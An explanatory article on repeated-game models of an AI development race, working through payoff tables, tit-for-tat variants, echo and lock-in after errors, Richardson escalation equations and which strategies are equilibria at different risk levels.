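# Reciprocal defection in repeated races: how tit-for-tat-like rules can sustain unsafe behaviour

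## The race game and the rules players can follow

Reciprocal defection occurs when two competitors each keep taking a risky or harmful action because the other took it last time. In game theory, to "defect" is to make a move that benefits one player at the other's expense, and to "cooperate" is to make a move that benefits both players if both make it. Suppose two companies are developing the same technology, and each decides every few months whether to finish its safety tests before moving on or to skip them. Company A skips its tests in March. Company B, which has always tested, notices and skips its own in June, and A responds by skipping again in September. Each company would resume testing if the other did so first, but neither goes first, so both keep skipping their tests.

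Both companies follow the same rule, which is to do whatever the competitor did last. If A had tested in March, B would have tested in June, and the rule would have kept both testing, with each aware that skipping a test would lead the other to skip one too. The same rule can therefore sustain either safe or unsafe behaviour. Which one it sustains depends on how the players start, the payoff from each move, and what goes wrong along the way. Working that out requires a game with specific numbers.

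### The rules of the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, built such a game for an experiment with people, who turned out to respond strongly to their opponent's last move. Two players each take the role of a company in a technological race. In every round both choose between Safe and Unsafe development, at the same moment and without seeing the other's choice. A Safe move takes a company one step forward, an Unsafe move one and a half. Each move also pays something at once, and the amount depends on both choices:

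| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company plays Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Company plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

These numbers come from dividing a benefit of 4 between the companies each round in proportion to their speed, then subtracting 1 from any company that plays Safe. Two Safe companies get 2 each, which leaves 1 after the subtraction, while two Unsafe companies keep the full 2. When one company plays Unsafe against a Safe rival, it takes 1.5/2.5 of the benefit, or 2.4, and the Safe company gets 1.6, which leaves 0.6. Each Safe move therefore lowers the pair's total earnings for that round by 1.

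The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it has a 20% chance of ending, so the expected length is nine rounds. The company with more steps at the end wins a prize of 100, and if the two are level they split it. The prize is much larger than the round payoffs. Nine rounds of mutual Safe play earn a company only 9 in round payoffs, while finishing half a step ahead instead of level earns it an extra 50 from the prize.

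However, a company can also suffer a setback and lose all its earnings, including its round payoffs. Its risk of a setback is the maximum risk, *p*, multiplied by the share of rounds in which it played Unsafe. The experiment set *p* to 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9.

Only a company that wins or ties faces the setback. A company that finishes behind gets no prize but keeps its round payoffs, however often it played Unsafe. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), who later ran the same game with language models as players, say in *Humans Are More Diverse* that this asymmetry makes Unsafe play a real gamble, because both companies build up risk but only one that wins or ties is exposed to it.

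The following example is calculated from these rules and does not appear in the paper. In a nine-round race with *p* = 0.6, Company A plays Unsafe in three rounds and Company B always plays Safe. A finishes with 10.5 steps to B's 9 and wins. It earns 13.2 from the rounds, and the prize raises its total to 113.2. Its setback risk is 0.6 × 3/9, or 0.2, which reduces its expected earnings to about 90.6. B earns 7.8. If A had played Safe throughout, the two would have tied and earned 59 each.

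The setback in this game is private, meaning it hurts only the company that took the risks. Fernández Domingos and Han list this as a limitation of their study, since many real safety failures also hurt other actors or society at large. Below, "jointly better" means better for the two companies together, without counting effects on anyone else.

### Prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock?

Take one round by itself. Unsafe pays more than Safe whatever the rival does: 2.4 against 1 if the rival is Safe, and 2 against 0.6 if the rival is Unsafe. In the language of game theory, Unsafe strictly dominates Safe. This looks like the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in the field, in which two suspects in separate cells must each decide whether to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of four payoffs:

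temptation > reward > punishment > sucker's payoff

When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation payoff and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff. Each player gets the reward when both cooperate and the punishment when both defect. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get the punishment, although each would have preferred the reward.

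Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. It need not be good for anyone, and this one is worse for both players than mutual cooperation.

In a single round of the race, the temptation is 2.4, the punishment 2, the reward 1 and the sucker's payoff 0.6. The punishment is larger than the reward, the reverse of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so two companies that both play Unsafe earn twice what they would earn by both playing Safe. Game theorists call a game with this ordering Deadlock. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) gave the example of a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer an arms race to arms control, and so have no mutual interest in cooperating. Oye advised analysts who observe a conflict to suspect Deadlock before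 asking why cooperation failed. If the race consisted only of these rounds, two companies that skipped their safety work would both prefer that outcome to mutual safety, and reciprocity would play no part in their behaviour.

The prize and the setback change this. Fernández Domingos and Han add up the expected earnings over a whole race. If both companies always play Safe, they tie, take 50 each and collect 1 in each of nine expected rounds, with no setback risk:

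50 + 9 × 1 = 59

If both always play Unsafe, they also tie, but they collect 2 per round and each loses everything with probability *p*:

(1 − *p*) × (50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − *p*)

Mutual Unsafe play saves each company 9 in safety costs but puts 68 at risk, so mutual Safe play is better for both once *p* exceeds 9/68, or about 0.13. Mutual Safe play is worth 59 to each company. Mutual Unsafe play is worth 61.2 at a maximum risk of 0.1, 27.2 at 0.6 and only 6.8 at 0.9. A game that is Deadlock in every round can therefore be a dilemma over its full length.

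How hard the dilemma is depends on what a company could gain by defecting. Suppose each company must commit in advance to one of two strategies, Always Safe (AS) or Always Unsafe (AU). An AU company that meets an AS company wins every time and has an expected payoff of 121.6(1 − *p*), while the AS company's is 5.4. Fernández Domingos and Han use these totals to find the Nash equilibria. The table below also matches each range of *p* to the named game whose payoff ordering it fits, a step that is not in their paper.

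| Maximum risk *p* | Kind of game between AS and AU | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13 | Deadlock | Both AU |
| 0.13 to 0.515 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both AU |
| 0.515 to 0.921 | Stag hunt | Both AS, and both AU |
| Above 0.921 | Safe dominates | Both AS |

The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by hunting whatever the other hunts. Likewise, when the race is a stag hunt, Safe is the best reply to Safe and Unsafe is the best reply to Unsafe, so a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. The race is a stag hunt at the two higher risk levels in the experiment, 0.6 and 0.9, and a Deadlock at the lowest, 0.1. None of the three is a prisoner's dilemma in the strict sense, so findings about the prisoner's dilemma may not carry over to these races.

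All of this assumes that each company picks one move and keeps it whatever its rival does. Fernández Domingos and Han find that when companies can also react to their rival's moves, mutual AS is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

### Repeated play and tit-for-tat

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can see what happened before. A strategy is a plan that gives a move for every possible history. A strategy is conditional if its next move depends on that history, for instance on the rival's last move or on the gap between the players.

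Repetition matters because players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves. This works best when nobody knows which round is the last. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known final round, both players defect in that round because no punishment can follow. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual solution, in which the game continues after each round with a fixed probability. The race does this after its fifth round.

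The most famous conditional strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which programs written by academics and hobbyists played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Tit-for-tat was one of the simplest programs entered, and it won both tournaments. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never defects first, retaliates at once, returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does, is not designed to outscore its opponent, and is easy to understand.

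Tit-for-tat's reputation is somewhat inflated. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code of the 63 programs in the second contest and reran the contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, so its original victory was not a fluke, but they also found that the original set of opponents suited it especially well.

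Repetition makes lasting cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation is not the only stable result. If the game is likely enough to continue, two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by switching to another plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two players who defect in every round are also in a Nash equilibrium.

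### Four strategies for the race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) introduced tit-for-tat to the study of AI races in *To regulate or not*, which presented the model that the game above is derived from. Alongside AS and AU, they considered Conditionally Safe (CS), which plays Safe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. They included it partly because a company that sees a rival gain speed by ignoring precautions may drop its own to avoid falling further behind. They also noted that this kind of copying promotes cooperation in other repeated dilemmas.

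Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth strategy because many participants in their experiment opened with Unsafe and only then began to respond to their opponent. Conditionally Antisocial Safe (CAS) plays Unsafe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. Pham and colleagues call the same strategy Conditional Unsafe. In the prisoner's dilemma literature, it corresponds to "suspicious" tit-for-tat, which differs from ordinary tit-for-tat only in its opening move.

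The two players' strategies determine every move in a race. The table gives the first four moves of the strategy on the left against each rival strategy, with S for Safe and U for Unsafe.

| | against AS | against AU | against CS | against CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AS** | S S S S | S S S S | S S S S | S S S S |
| **AU** | U U U U | U U U U | U U U U | U U U U |
| **CS** | S S S S | S U U U | S S S S | S U S U |
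| **CAS** | U S S S | U U U U | U S U S | U U U U |

Two CS companies play Safe for the whole race, just as two AS companies do, because neither ever has anything to retaliate against. A CS company facing AU plays Safe once, falls half a step behind, and then plays Unsafe for the rest of the race like its rival, so it never catches up. A CAS company facing AS plays Unsafe once and then Safe to the end, which leaves it half a step ahead with very little setback risk.

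When CS meets CAS, the two companies open with different moves, and each then copies the other's previous move. They therefore take turns playing Unsafe and are never both Safe in the same round.

Two CAS companies play Unsafe in every round because each plays Safe only after the other has. Two AU companies would also play Unsafe in every round, but an AU company would continue even if its rival switched to Safe, whereas a CAS company would switch to Safe in the next round.

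## How one unsafe move leads to another: echo, lock-in and escalation

When two companies copy each other, they tend to keep doing whatever they did last. Researchers describe both cooperation and unsafe play as self-reinforcing. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) argued that once people learn that reciprocity works, more of them adopt it, and starting trouble becomes less rewarding. Fernández Domingos and Han asked whether an intervention could interrupt reciprocal Unsafe play before it becomes self-reinforcing.

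One unsafe move can lead to more in three ways. In an echo, two companies that copy each other take turns playing Unsafe after a single unsafe move. In a lock-in, both companies have just played Unsafe, and neither company's rule will return it to safe play. In escalation, each response is larger than the move that provoked it. Echoes and lock-ins keep the amount of unsafe play constant because each unsafe move causes one more, while escalation increases it.

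### Echo

Suppose two CS companies are both playing Safe, and in round 3 Company A plays Unsafe by accident. Perhaps one of its teams releases a product without knowing that the safety tests are unfinished. Both companies follow their rule in all the other rounds.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | S | S | **U** | S | U | S | U | S | U |
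| Company B | S | S | S | U | S | U | S | U | S |

In round 4, B copies A's slip from round 3, while A returns to Safe because B was Safe in round 3. In round 5, A copies B's unsafe move and B copies A's safe one, and they keep alternating in this way until the race ends. From round 3 on, the moves match those between CAS and CS from round 1.

A moves half a step ahead in each odd round, and B draws level in the next. A therefore wins if the race ends after an odd number of rounds, and the two tie if it ends after an even number. Under the race's stopping rule, A's chance of winning is 5 in 9. If A had slipped in round 4 instead, it would be ahead after even rounds, and its chance of winning would be 4 in 9. Because the outcome depends on when the race ends, Fernández Domingos and Han estimated the payoffs for copying strategies by simulating 10,000 races for each pairing.

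The table below shows how the slip changes expected earnings at a maximum risk of 0.6. These figures follow from the rules of the race and do not appear in the paper.

| | Race ends after round 8 | Race ends after round 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Each company, no slip | 58 | 59 |
| Company A, after slipping in round 3 | 47.3 | 83.2 |
| Company B, after A's slip | 47.3 | 11.6 |

With one extra round, A gains about 36 points and B loses about as many. In both cases, the two together earn over 20 points less than they would have without the slip.

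All of that loss comes from the setback risk. Without that risk, two companies that take turns playing Unsafe would average 1.5 per round, compared with 1 for mutual Safe play, so an echo would benefit both. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, taking turns defecting is worse for both players than steady cooperation, which Axelrod includes in the game's definition.

### Lock-in

A second slip can turn the echo into something worse, for example if A also plays Unsafe by accident in round 6, when its rule called for Safe.

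| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | S | S | **U** | S | U | **U** | U | U | U |
| Company B | S | S | S | U | S | U | U | U | U |

B is due to play Unsafe in round 6, so both companies play Unsafe in that round. Each then copies the other's unsafe move in round 7 and every later round. Two CAS companies are in this position from the start.

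This happened in Axelrod's first tournament. One program, JOSS, copied its opponent like tit-for-tat, except that it defected 10% of the time after the opponent cooperated. In the 200-move game against tit-for-tat that Axelrod printed, both programs cooperated for five moves, and then JOSS defected on the sixth. That started an echo, with JOSS defecting on even moves and tit-for-tat on odd ones. On move 25 JOSS defected again out of turn, and from then on both programs defected on every move. Tit-for-tat finished with 236 points and JOSS with 241. Steady cooperation would have earned each of them 600.

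Axelrod's explanation was that the programs' designers had not thought far enough ahead. They saw that defecting brings an immediate gain, and many saw that the opponent might retaliate. Fewer saw that their own program would then respond to the retaliation and so, after a short delay, punish itself for the first defection.

Accidents can also reduce unsafe play. If the company due to play Unsafe in an echo plays Safe by mistake, both companies play Safe in that round and the echo ends. In a lock-in, one accidental Safe move brings back the echo. Two companies that copy each other and sometimes err will therefore move between mutual Safe play, echo and lock-in.

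### What rare errors do in the long run

To calculate how much time the pair spends in each, let *e* be the probability that a company makes the opposite move to the one its rule gives, and suppose the two companies err independently. After any round the pair is in one of four states, which the table labels with A's move first. Each row gives the probabilities of the next state. The entries are a special case of a general formula in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025).

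| From | to SS | to SU | to US | to UU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | (1−*e*)² | *e*(1−*e*) | *e*(1−*e*) | *e*² |
| SU | *e*(1−*e*) | *e*² | (1−*e*)² | *e*(1−*e*) |
| US | *e*(1−*e*) | (1−*e*)² | *e*² | *e*(1−*e*) |
| UU | *e*² | *e*(1−*e*) | *e*(1−*e*) | (1−*e*)² |

In the second row, A was Safe and B was Unsafe, so copying gives US. That happens if neither company errs, with probability (1−*e*)². If only A errs, both are Safe, and if only B errs, both are Unsafe.

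Each row adds up to 1, as it must. Each column also adds up to 1:

(1−*e*)² + *e*(1−*e*) + *e*(1−*e*) + *e*² = 1

Suppose that all four states are equally likely. Each column sums to 1, so each state has a one-quarter chance of coming next, and the states stay equally likely. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, explain that the pair ends up there wherever it starts because a pair like this has only one long-run distribution as long as errors can occur. Company A plays Unsafe in two of the four states, US and UU, and B does so in SU and UU. Half of all moves are therefore unsafe in the long run, and this share does not depend on *e*.

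It seems odd that one error in a thousand moves should do as much damage as one in ten. The reason is that copying never corrects an error. Follow a single move as it passes between the companies: A's move in round 1, B's copy of it in round 2, A's copy of that in round 3. Each time there is a chance *e* that Safe turns into Unsafe or the reverse, and the next company copies the result faithfully. The move is Unsafe in round *t* if it has flipped an odd number of times, which has probability

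½ × [1 − (1 − 2*e*)^*t*]

For any *e* between 0 and 1, the power of (1 − 2*e*) shrinks towards zero, so the probability approaches one half. A smaller *e* only slows this. The next table applies the formula to two CS companies.

| Chance that a company plays Unsafe | 10% errors | 1% errors | 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 9 | 43% | 8% | 0.9% |
| Round 100 | 50% | 43% | 9% |
| Round 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 43% |

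When errors are ten times rarer, the decline takes about ten times as long. This fits Yi and colleagues' estimate that players escape from a repeating pattern on a time scale of 1/*e*, where *e* is the error rate. In a nine-round race with 1% errors, only about 5% of all moves would be Unsafe, so the long-run result is a poor guide to races that short. It matters for rivals that face each other hundreds of times or often misread each other.

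Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat's performance falls drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. However, tit-for-tat won again when Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misperceive the other's last move. By the formula above, two tit-for-tat players in a 200-move game with 1% errors would defect in about 38% of their moves. Tit-for-tat could still win the tournament because it only had to score better than the other entries, which faced the same noise.

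The figure of one half also assumes that accidental Safe moves are as likely as accidental Unsafe ones, which may not hold for companies. A company seems more likely to skip a test by mistake than to run a full set of tests by mistake. If a company due to play Safe slips with probability *a*, and one due to play Unsafe slips with probability *b*, the same reasoning gives a long-run Unsafe share of *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* at 2% and *b* at 1%, two thirds of moves are Unsafe in the long run. If *b* is zero and *a* is not, all moves eventually become Unsafe.

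Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) found a similar one-way drift in groups in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*. In their model, each player has a separate repeated game with each of several partners, but what happens with one partner sometimes affects the player's move towards another, which they call crosstalk. When they put one player that always defects in a grid with 24 tit-for-tat players, defection spread until everyone defected, because the constant defector kept adding defections and nobody cooperated unprompted to offset them. When the 24 players instead forgave a third of the defections they met, only the defector's neighbours earned noticeably less.

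### Escalation

During the First World War, a British officer took over a quiet stretch of trench from French troops, who told him that they fired two shots for every one that came over but never fired first. Axelrod quotes this as an example of restraint, because the enemy understood the code and had good reason not to start. But if both sides had followed this rule, one stray shot would have brought two in reply, then four, then eight, reaching 1,024 shots by the tenth reply.

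The outcome depends on both sides' rules. If the enemy had returned only 0.4 shots for each one received, a stray enemy shot would have brought two French shots, then on average 0.8 enemy shots, 1.6 French shots and 0.64 enemy shots. The firing would have died out because the product of the two response rates, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, is below 1. With two-for-one on both sides, the product is 4 and the firing escalates.

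Delay can also make a response too large. Axelrod argued that a superpower should respond promptly and moderately to small violations of an arms control agreement, because letting them accumulate may require a response big enough to provoke further trouble.

The race leaves little room for escalation, since no move is worse than Unsafe, but a company could still answer one Unsafe move with two. If both companies did so, a slip by A in round 3 would lead B to play Unsafe in rounds 4 and 5. A would respond to the first of these in round 5, and from then on both would play Unsafe in every round. With only two moves available, escalation can go no further and becomes a lock-in. Real companies have more room to escalate, because they can cut one test, then several, then the whole safety team.

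The best-known model of escalation without a ceiling comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Let *x* and *y* be the levels of arms of two countries. Their rates of change are

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

The reaction coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country builds in response to the other's arms. The restraining coefficients *α* and *β* measure how much the expense and fatigue of each country's own arms hold it back. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances, and are negative if a country is content.

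Suppose the second country holds its arms fixed. The first then settles where *αx* = *ky* + *g*, so each extra unit of *y* eventually adds *k*/*α* units to *x*. In the same way, each extra unit of *x* adds *l*/*β* to *y*. An extra unit that goes once around the loop comes back as *kl*/*αβ* units. If that is less than 1, disturbances die out, and if it is more than 1, they grow. The arms race is therefore stable when

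*αβ* > *kl*

*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, proves this from the equation for the growth rates of a disturbance, λ² + (*α* + *β*)λ + *αβ* − *kl* = 0. The equation has two real solutions, and both are negative exactly when *αβ* exceeds *kl*. Two negative solutions mean that every disturbance shrinks.

In this numerical example, both restraining coefficients are 1, both grievances are 10, and both countries start with no arms. The table compares reaction coefficients of 0.5 (*kl* = 0.25) with coefficients of 1.5 (*kl* = 2.25).

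| Arms of each country | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction 0.5 (stable) | 12.6 | 17.3 | 19.9 |
| Reaction 1.5 (unstable) | 34.4 | 127.8 | 2,948 |

In the stable case both countries approach 20 and stay there. They still react to each other, but each reaction is smaller than what caused it.

A race can be unstable even when neither country is hostile. If the reaction coefficients stay at 1.5 but both countries are content, with *g* and *h* at −10, there is now a balance point at 20, but it is unstable. If both countries start at 19, they disarm completely in about six years. If both start at 21, they reach 168 by year 10. Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness, which his equations represent as large *k* and *l*, not large *g* and *h*.

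In the model, wanting to keep up also does not by itself cause escalation. In a second version, which the lecture notes describe as driven by rivalry, each country reacts to the gap between the other's arms and its own. This version is always stable because a country's reaction weakens as it catches up. Richardson thought this version was inadequate on its own, since arms races do occur.

Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that three countries can form an unstable group even if every pair among them is stable. For example, if all restraining coefficients are 1 and all reaction coefficients are 0.6, any two countries are stable because the product of their reaction coefficients, 0.36, is less than the product of their restraining coefficients, 1. In a group of three, however, each country reacts to two others, so its total reaction of 1.2 exceeds its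 restraint of 1, and all three keep arming. Richardson did not regard such an outcome as inevitable, and Smith quotes his remark that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

Axelrod worried that under tit-for-tat a feud can continue indefinitely, like the decades-long family feuds in Albania and the Middle East, and proposed returning only nine-tenths of what one receives. If both sides do this, the product of their response rates is 0.81, so each exchange is smaller than the last. Each side still has a reason not to attack first, because the retaliation is almost as large as the attack.

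Each move in the race is either Safe or Unsafe, but a company can soften its retaliation by copying an Unsafe move with a probability of 90% and otherwise playing Safe. In the long run, with a 1% error rate, this reduces the Unsafe share between two such companies from 50% to about 8%. It helps much less within a single short race, because an echo that starts in round 3 still has a 53% chance of reaching round 9. A short race needs a more forgiving rule, or one under which a company that plays Unsafe by mistake makes amends.

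### Two companies that never respond

Two AU companies fit the definition of a lock-in, but neither is reciprocating, because each ignores what its rival does. Two CAS companies produce the same record and earn the same payoffs, but every Unsafe move after the first round is a response to the other company.

Someone who sees only the record cannot tell these pairs apart until one company changes its moves. Suppose Company A plays Safe in rounds 5 and 6 regardless of its rule, and then goes back to copying. If B is a CAS company, it copies A in round 6, and both companies play Safe from then on. If B is an AU company, it keeps playing Unsafe, and A falls a full step behind. A loses the prize in both cases, because even a CAS rival gains half a step in round 5 that A never recovers. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

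A CS company facing an AU company is a mixed case because only the CS company responds to its rival. If the AU company changed its behaviour, the CS company would follow, but the AU company would not follow a change by the CS company.

The same difficulty arises with arms races. Smith points out that two countries' arms can grow exponentially without either reacting to the other, for instance if each has a powerful arms industry at home or both are reacting to a third country. The cause matters to anyone trying to stop a race, because getting one of two CAS companies to play Safe for two rounds is enough to stop both from playing Unsafe, while an AU company stays as unsafe as before even if the other plays Safe.

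## When the threat of retaliation keeps both sides safe

Two CS companies stay safe only as long as neither makes the first Unsafe move. The usual reason to expect restraint is that a company has something to lose by playing Unsafe if it knows its rival will copy the move. This reasoning works well in the prisoner's dilemma. In the race, the threat of retaliation deters a company that would play Unsafe once and then stop, but it barely deters one that would play Unsafe throughout.

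### Why retaliation deters in the prisoner's dilemma

The deterrence argument needs three premises. The players must care about future rounds, because retaliation comes one round after the harmful move. The rival must see that move. And the offender must lose more from the retaliation than it gained from the move.

Axelrod's tournaments paid 5 for temptation, 3 for reward, 1 for punishment and 0 for the sucker. Let *w* be the chance that another round follows. A player who defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If it then keeps defecting, it gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. On average there are *w*/(1 − *w*) later rounds, so the loss is at least as large as the gain when

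2 × *w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 2, or *w* ≥ 1/2

The player could instead return to cooperation at once. It then gets 0 instead of 3 in the round when tit-for-tat retaliates, and after that both cooperate again. The loss of 3 occurs only if there is a next round, so this plan fails when

3*w* ≥ 2, or *w* ≥ 2/3

In general, *w* must be at least both (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) and (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), where *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* are the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoffs. Axelrod proved that when both conditions hold, no strategy does better against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat itself. The table gives a player's expected total against tit-for-tat.

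| Chance of another round | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| Always defect | 5.7 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Defect and cooperate in turn | 6.0 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 26.3 |

When the chance that the race continues is 0.6, steady defection no longer does better than cooperation, but defecting every other round still does. At 0.8, the chance that the race continues after its fifth round, cooperation does better than both.

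Poor visibility has the same effect as impatience. If the rival notices each defection only with probability *q*, it retaliates only that often, and *qw* replaces *w* in both conditions. With *w* at 0.8, the rival must notice at least 83% of defections for the threat to keep both sides safe. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants saw their opponent's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position after every round, so visibility was not a problem.

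Even in the prisoner's dilemma, this kind of equilibrium is not fully secure. *Game theory in biology*, a review of the field, reports that researchers noticed fairly soon after Axelrod's early work that tit-for-tat is not evolutionarily stable, meaning that other strategies can invade a population of tit-for-tat players. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* gives one reason, which is that a tit-for-tat player cannot tell an unconditional cooperator from another tit-for-tat player. Unconditional cooperators, who do not retaliate, can therefore enter the population unnoticed. The same applies to the race, where AS and CS each earn 59 against a CS company.

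### What retaliation costs in the race

The race continues often enough, and the players see each other's moves. It is the premise about the cost of retaliation that fails.

In each round, a company that plays Safe instead of Unsafe gives up 1.4 and adds 0.4 to its rival's earnings, whatever the rival does. Game theorists call a game additive if each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on its own move and another that depends on its rival's. In *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) work out when a rule that reacts only to the rival's last move is an equilibrium of such a game, if the game goes on indefinitely and later rounds count as much as early ones. To check a rule, it is enough to know which moves it makes against itself and what a rival would earn against it by making the same move in every round.

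CS fails this test when only the round payoffs are counted. A rival that always plays Safe against CS earns 1 per round, while one that always plays Unsafe earns 2. More patience would not change this, because *w* would have to be 3.5 for the loss of 0.4 in the next round to offset the immediate gain of 1.4, and a probability cannot exceed 1. CAS passes the test because a company facing it earns more by always playing Unsafe. Without the prize and the setback, copying could therefore support unsafe play but not safe play.

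The prize makes deterrence harder still. A CS company never makes up the half step it loses to an AU rival in round 1, because copying the rival only matches its speed. The CS company could catch up only if the rival played Safe, which the rival has no reason to do. The CS company also cannot retaliate harder, because no move is faster than Unsafe.

The next table shows the expected payoff of each strategy on the left in a race of exactly nine rounds. The entries follow from the rules.

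| | against AS | against AU | against CS | against CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AS** | 59 | 5.4 | 59 | 8.6 |
| **AU** | 121.6(1 − *p*) | 68(1 − *p*) | 118.4(1 − *p*) | 68(1 − *p*) |
| **CS** | 59 | 16.6 | 59 | 12.6 |
| **CAS** | 110.4(1 − *p*/9) | 68(1 − *p*) | 114.4(1 − 5*p*/9) | 68(1 − *p*) |

An AU company earns 121.6(1 − *p*) against a rival that never retaliates and 118.4(1 − *p*) against one that always does. Retaliation lowers its payoff by 0.4 in each of eight rounds, or less than 3% in total. The company that retaliates gains much more, earning 16.6 instead of 5.4. Copying an AU company is therefore worthwhile as self-defence, but it does very little to deter that company.

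The main thing that can deter an AU company is its own setback risk, which it would face even if its rival never reacted. Playing Unsafe throughout stops being worthwhile once *p* reaches 0.515 against an AS rival, or 0.502 against a CS rival. The threat of retaliation therefore lowers the risk needed to deter Unsafe play by only about 0.013.

Retaliation is far more effective against a CAS company. It would have a nearly risk-free lead over AS, but against CS it gets caught in an echo. It plays Unsafe in about half of all rounds, which raises its setback risk, and if the number of rounds is even, it ties instead of winning. In an eight-round race, each company expects 62(1 − *p*/2).

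Averaging over all possible race lengths is more representative than using any single length. On average, CAS's expected payoff is about 110.4 − 14.4*p* against AS and 91.8 − 50.2*p* against CS, where *p* is the maximum risk. At *p* = 0.9, this is 97.4 against AS, which never retaliates, but only 46.6 against CS, which does. Two CS companies earn 59 each, so at this risk retaliation makes an opening Unsafe move worse than starting safe.

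### Which strategies are equilibria

AS is never an equilibrium once CAS is available. A company that knows its rival will always play Safe can gain half a step by playing Unsafe in round 1, then play Safe for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race with *p* at 0.9, its setback risk is only 10%, and it earns 99.4 instead of the 59 it would get from a tie, while its rival earns 8.6. Even with *p* at 1, CAS would earn about 96 on average against AS. Raising the maximum risk does little to stop this, because the risk depends on the share of unsafe rounds and one unsafe round is enough to win.

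The next table shows a company's expected payoff from each of the other three strategies against each possible rival, averaged over race lengths. The highest payoff against each rival is in bold. A strategy is an equilibrium if it is a best reply to itself, so CS, for example, is an equilibrium wherever its payoff against a CS rival is in bold. The figures are calculated from the rules of the race, and the 0.7 column covers a risk level that was not in the experiment.

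| Rival | Company | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS | AS or CS | 59 | 59 | **59** | **59** |
| CS | AU | **106.6** | 47.4 | 35.5 | 11.8 |
| CS | CAS | 86.8 | **61.6** | 56.6 | 46.6 |
| AU | AS | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| AU | CS | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | **16.6** |
| AU | AU or CAS | **61.2** | **27.2** | **20.4** | 6.8 |
| CAS | AS | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
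| CAS | CS | 33.8 | 26.6 | **25.2** | **22.4** |
| CAS | AU or CAS | **61.2** | **27.2** | 20.4 | 6.8 |

These figures give the same equilibria that Fernández Domingos and Han report for the three risk levels in the experiment. AU and CAS are equilibria at risk levels of 0.1 and 0.6, and CS is the only equilibrium at 0.9.

At a maximum risk of 0.1, the threat of retaliation cannot deter unsafe play. An AU company facing CS earns 106.6, far more than the 59 from staying safe, and even mutual Unsafe play yields 61.2. At 0.6, the margins are much smaller. Always playing Unsafe no longer earns more than staying safe against a CS rival, but opening with Unsafe and then copying earns 61.6, 2.6 more than staying safe. Mutual CAS play remains an equilibrium by an even smaller margin, 27.2 against 26.6. A slightly higher maximum risk would reverse both comparisons, so the equilibria at 0.6 are a poor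 guide to what happens at nearby levels.

### Two equilibria at a maximum risk of 0.7

At a maximum risk of 0.7, mutual CS and mutual AU are both equilibria. Two CS companies earn 59 each, and either would earn 56.6 if it alone switched to CAS or 35.5 if it alone switched to AU. Two AU companies earn 20.4 each, and either would earn 16.6 if it alone switched to CS. Mutual AU is the clearest case of an avoidable trap in the game, because the two companies could earn almost three times as much under the same rules if each expected the other to start safely.

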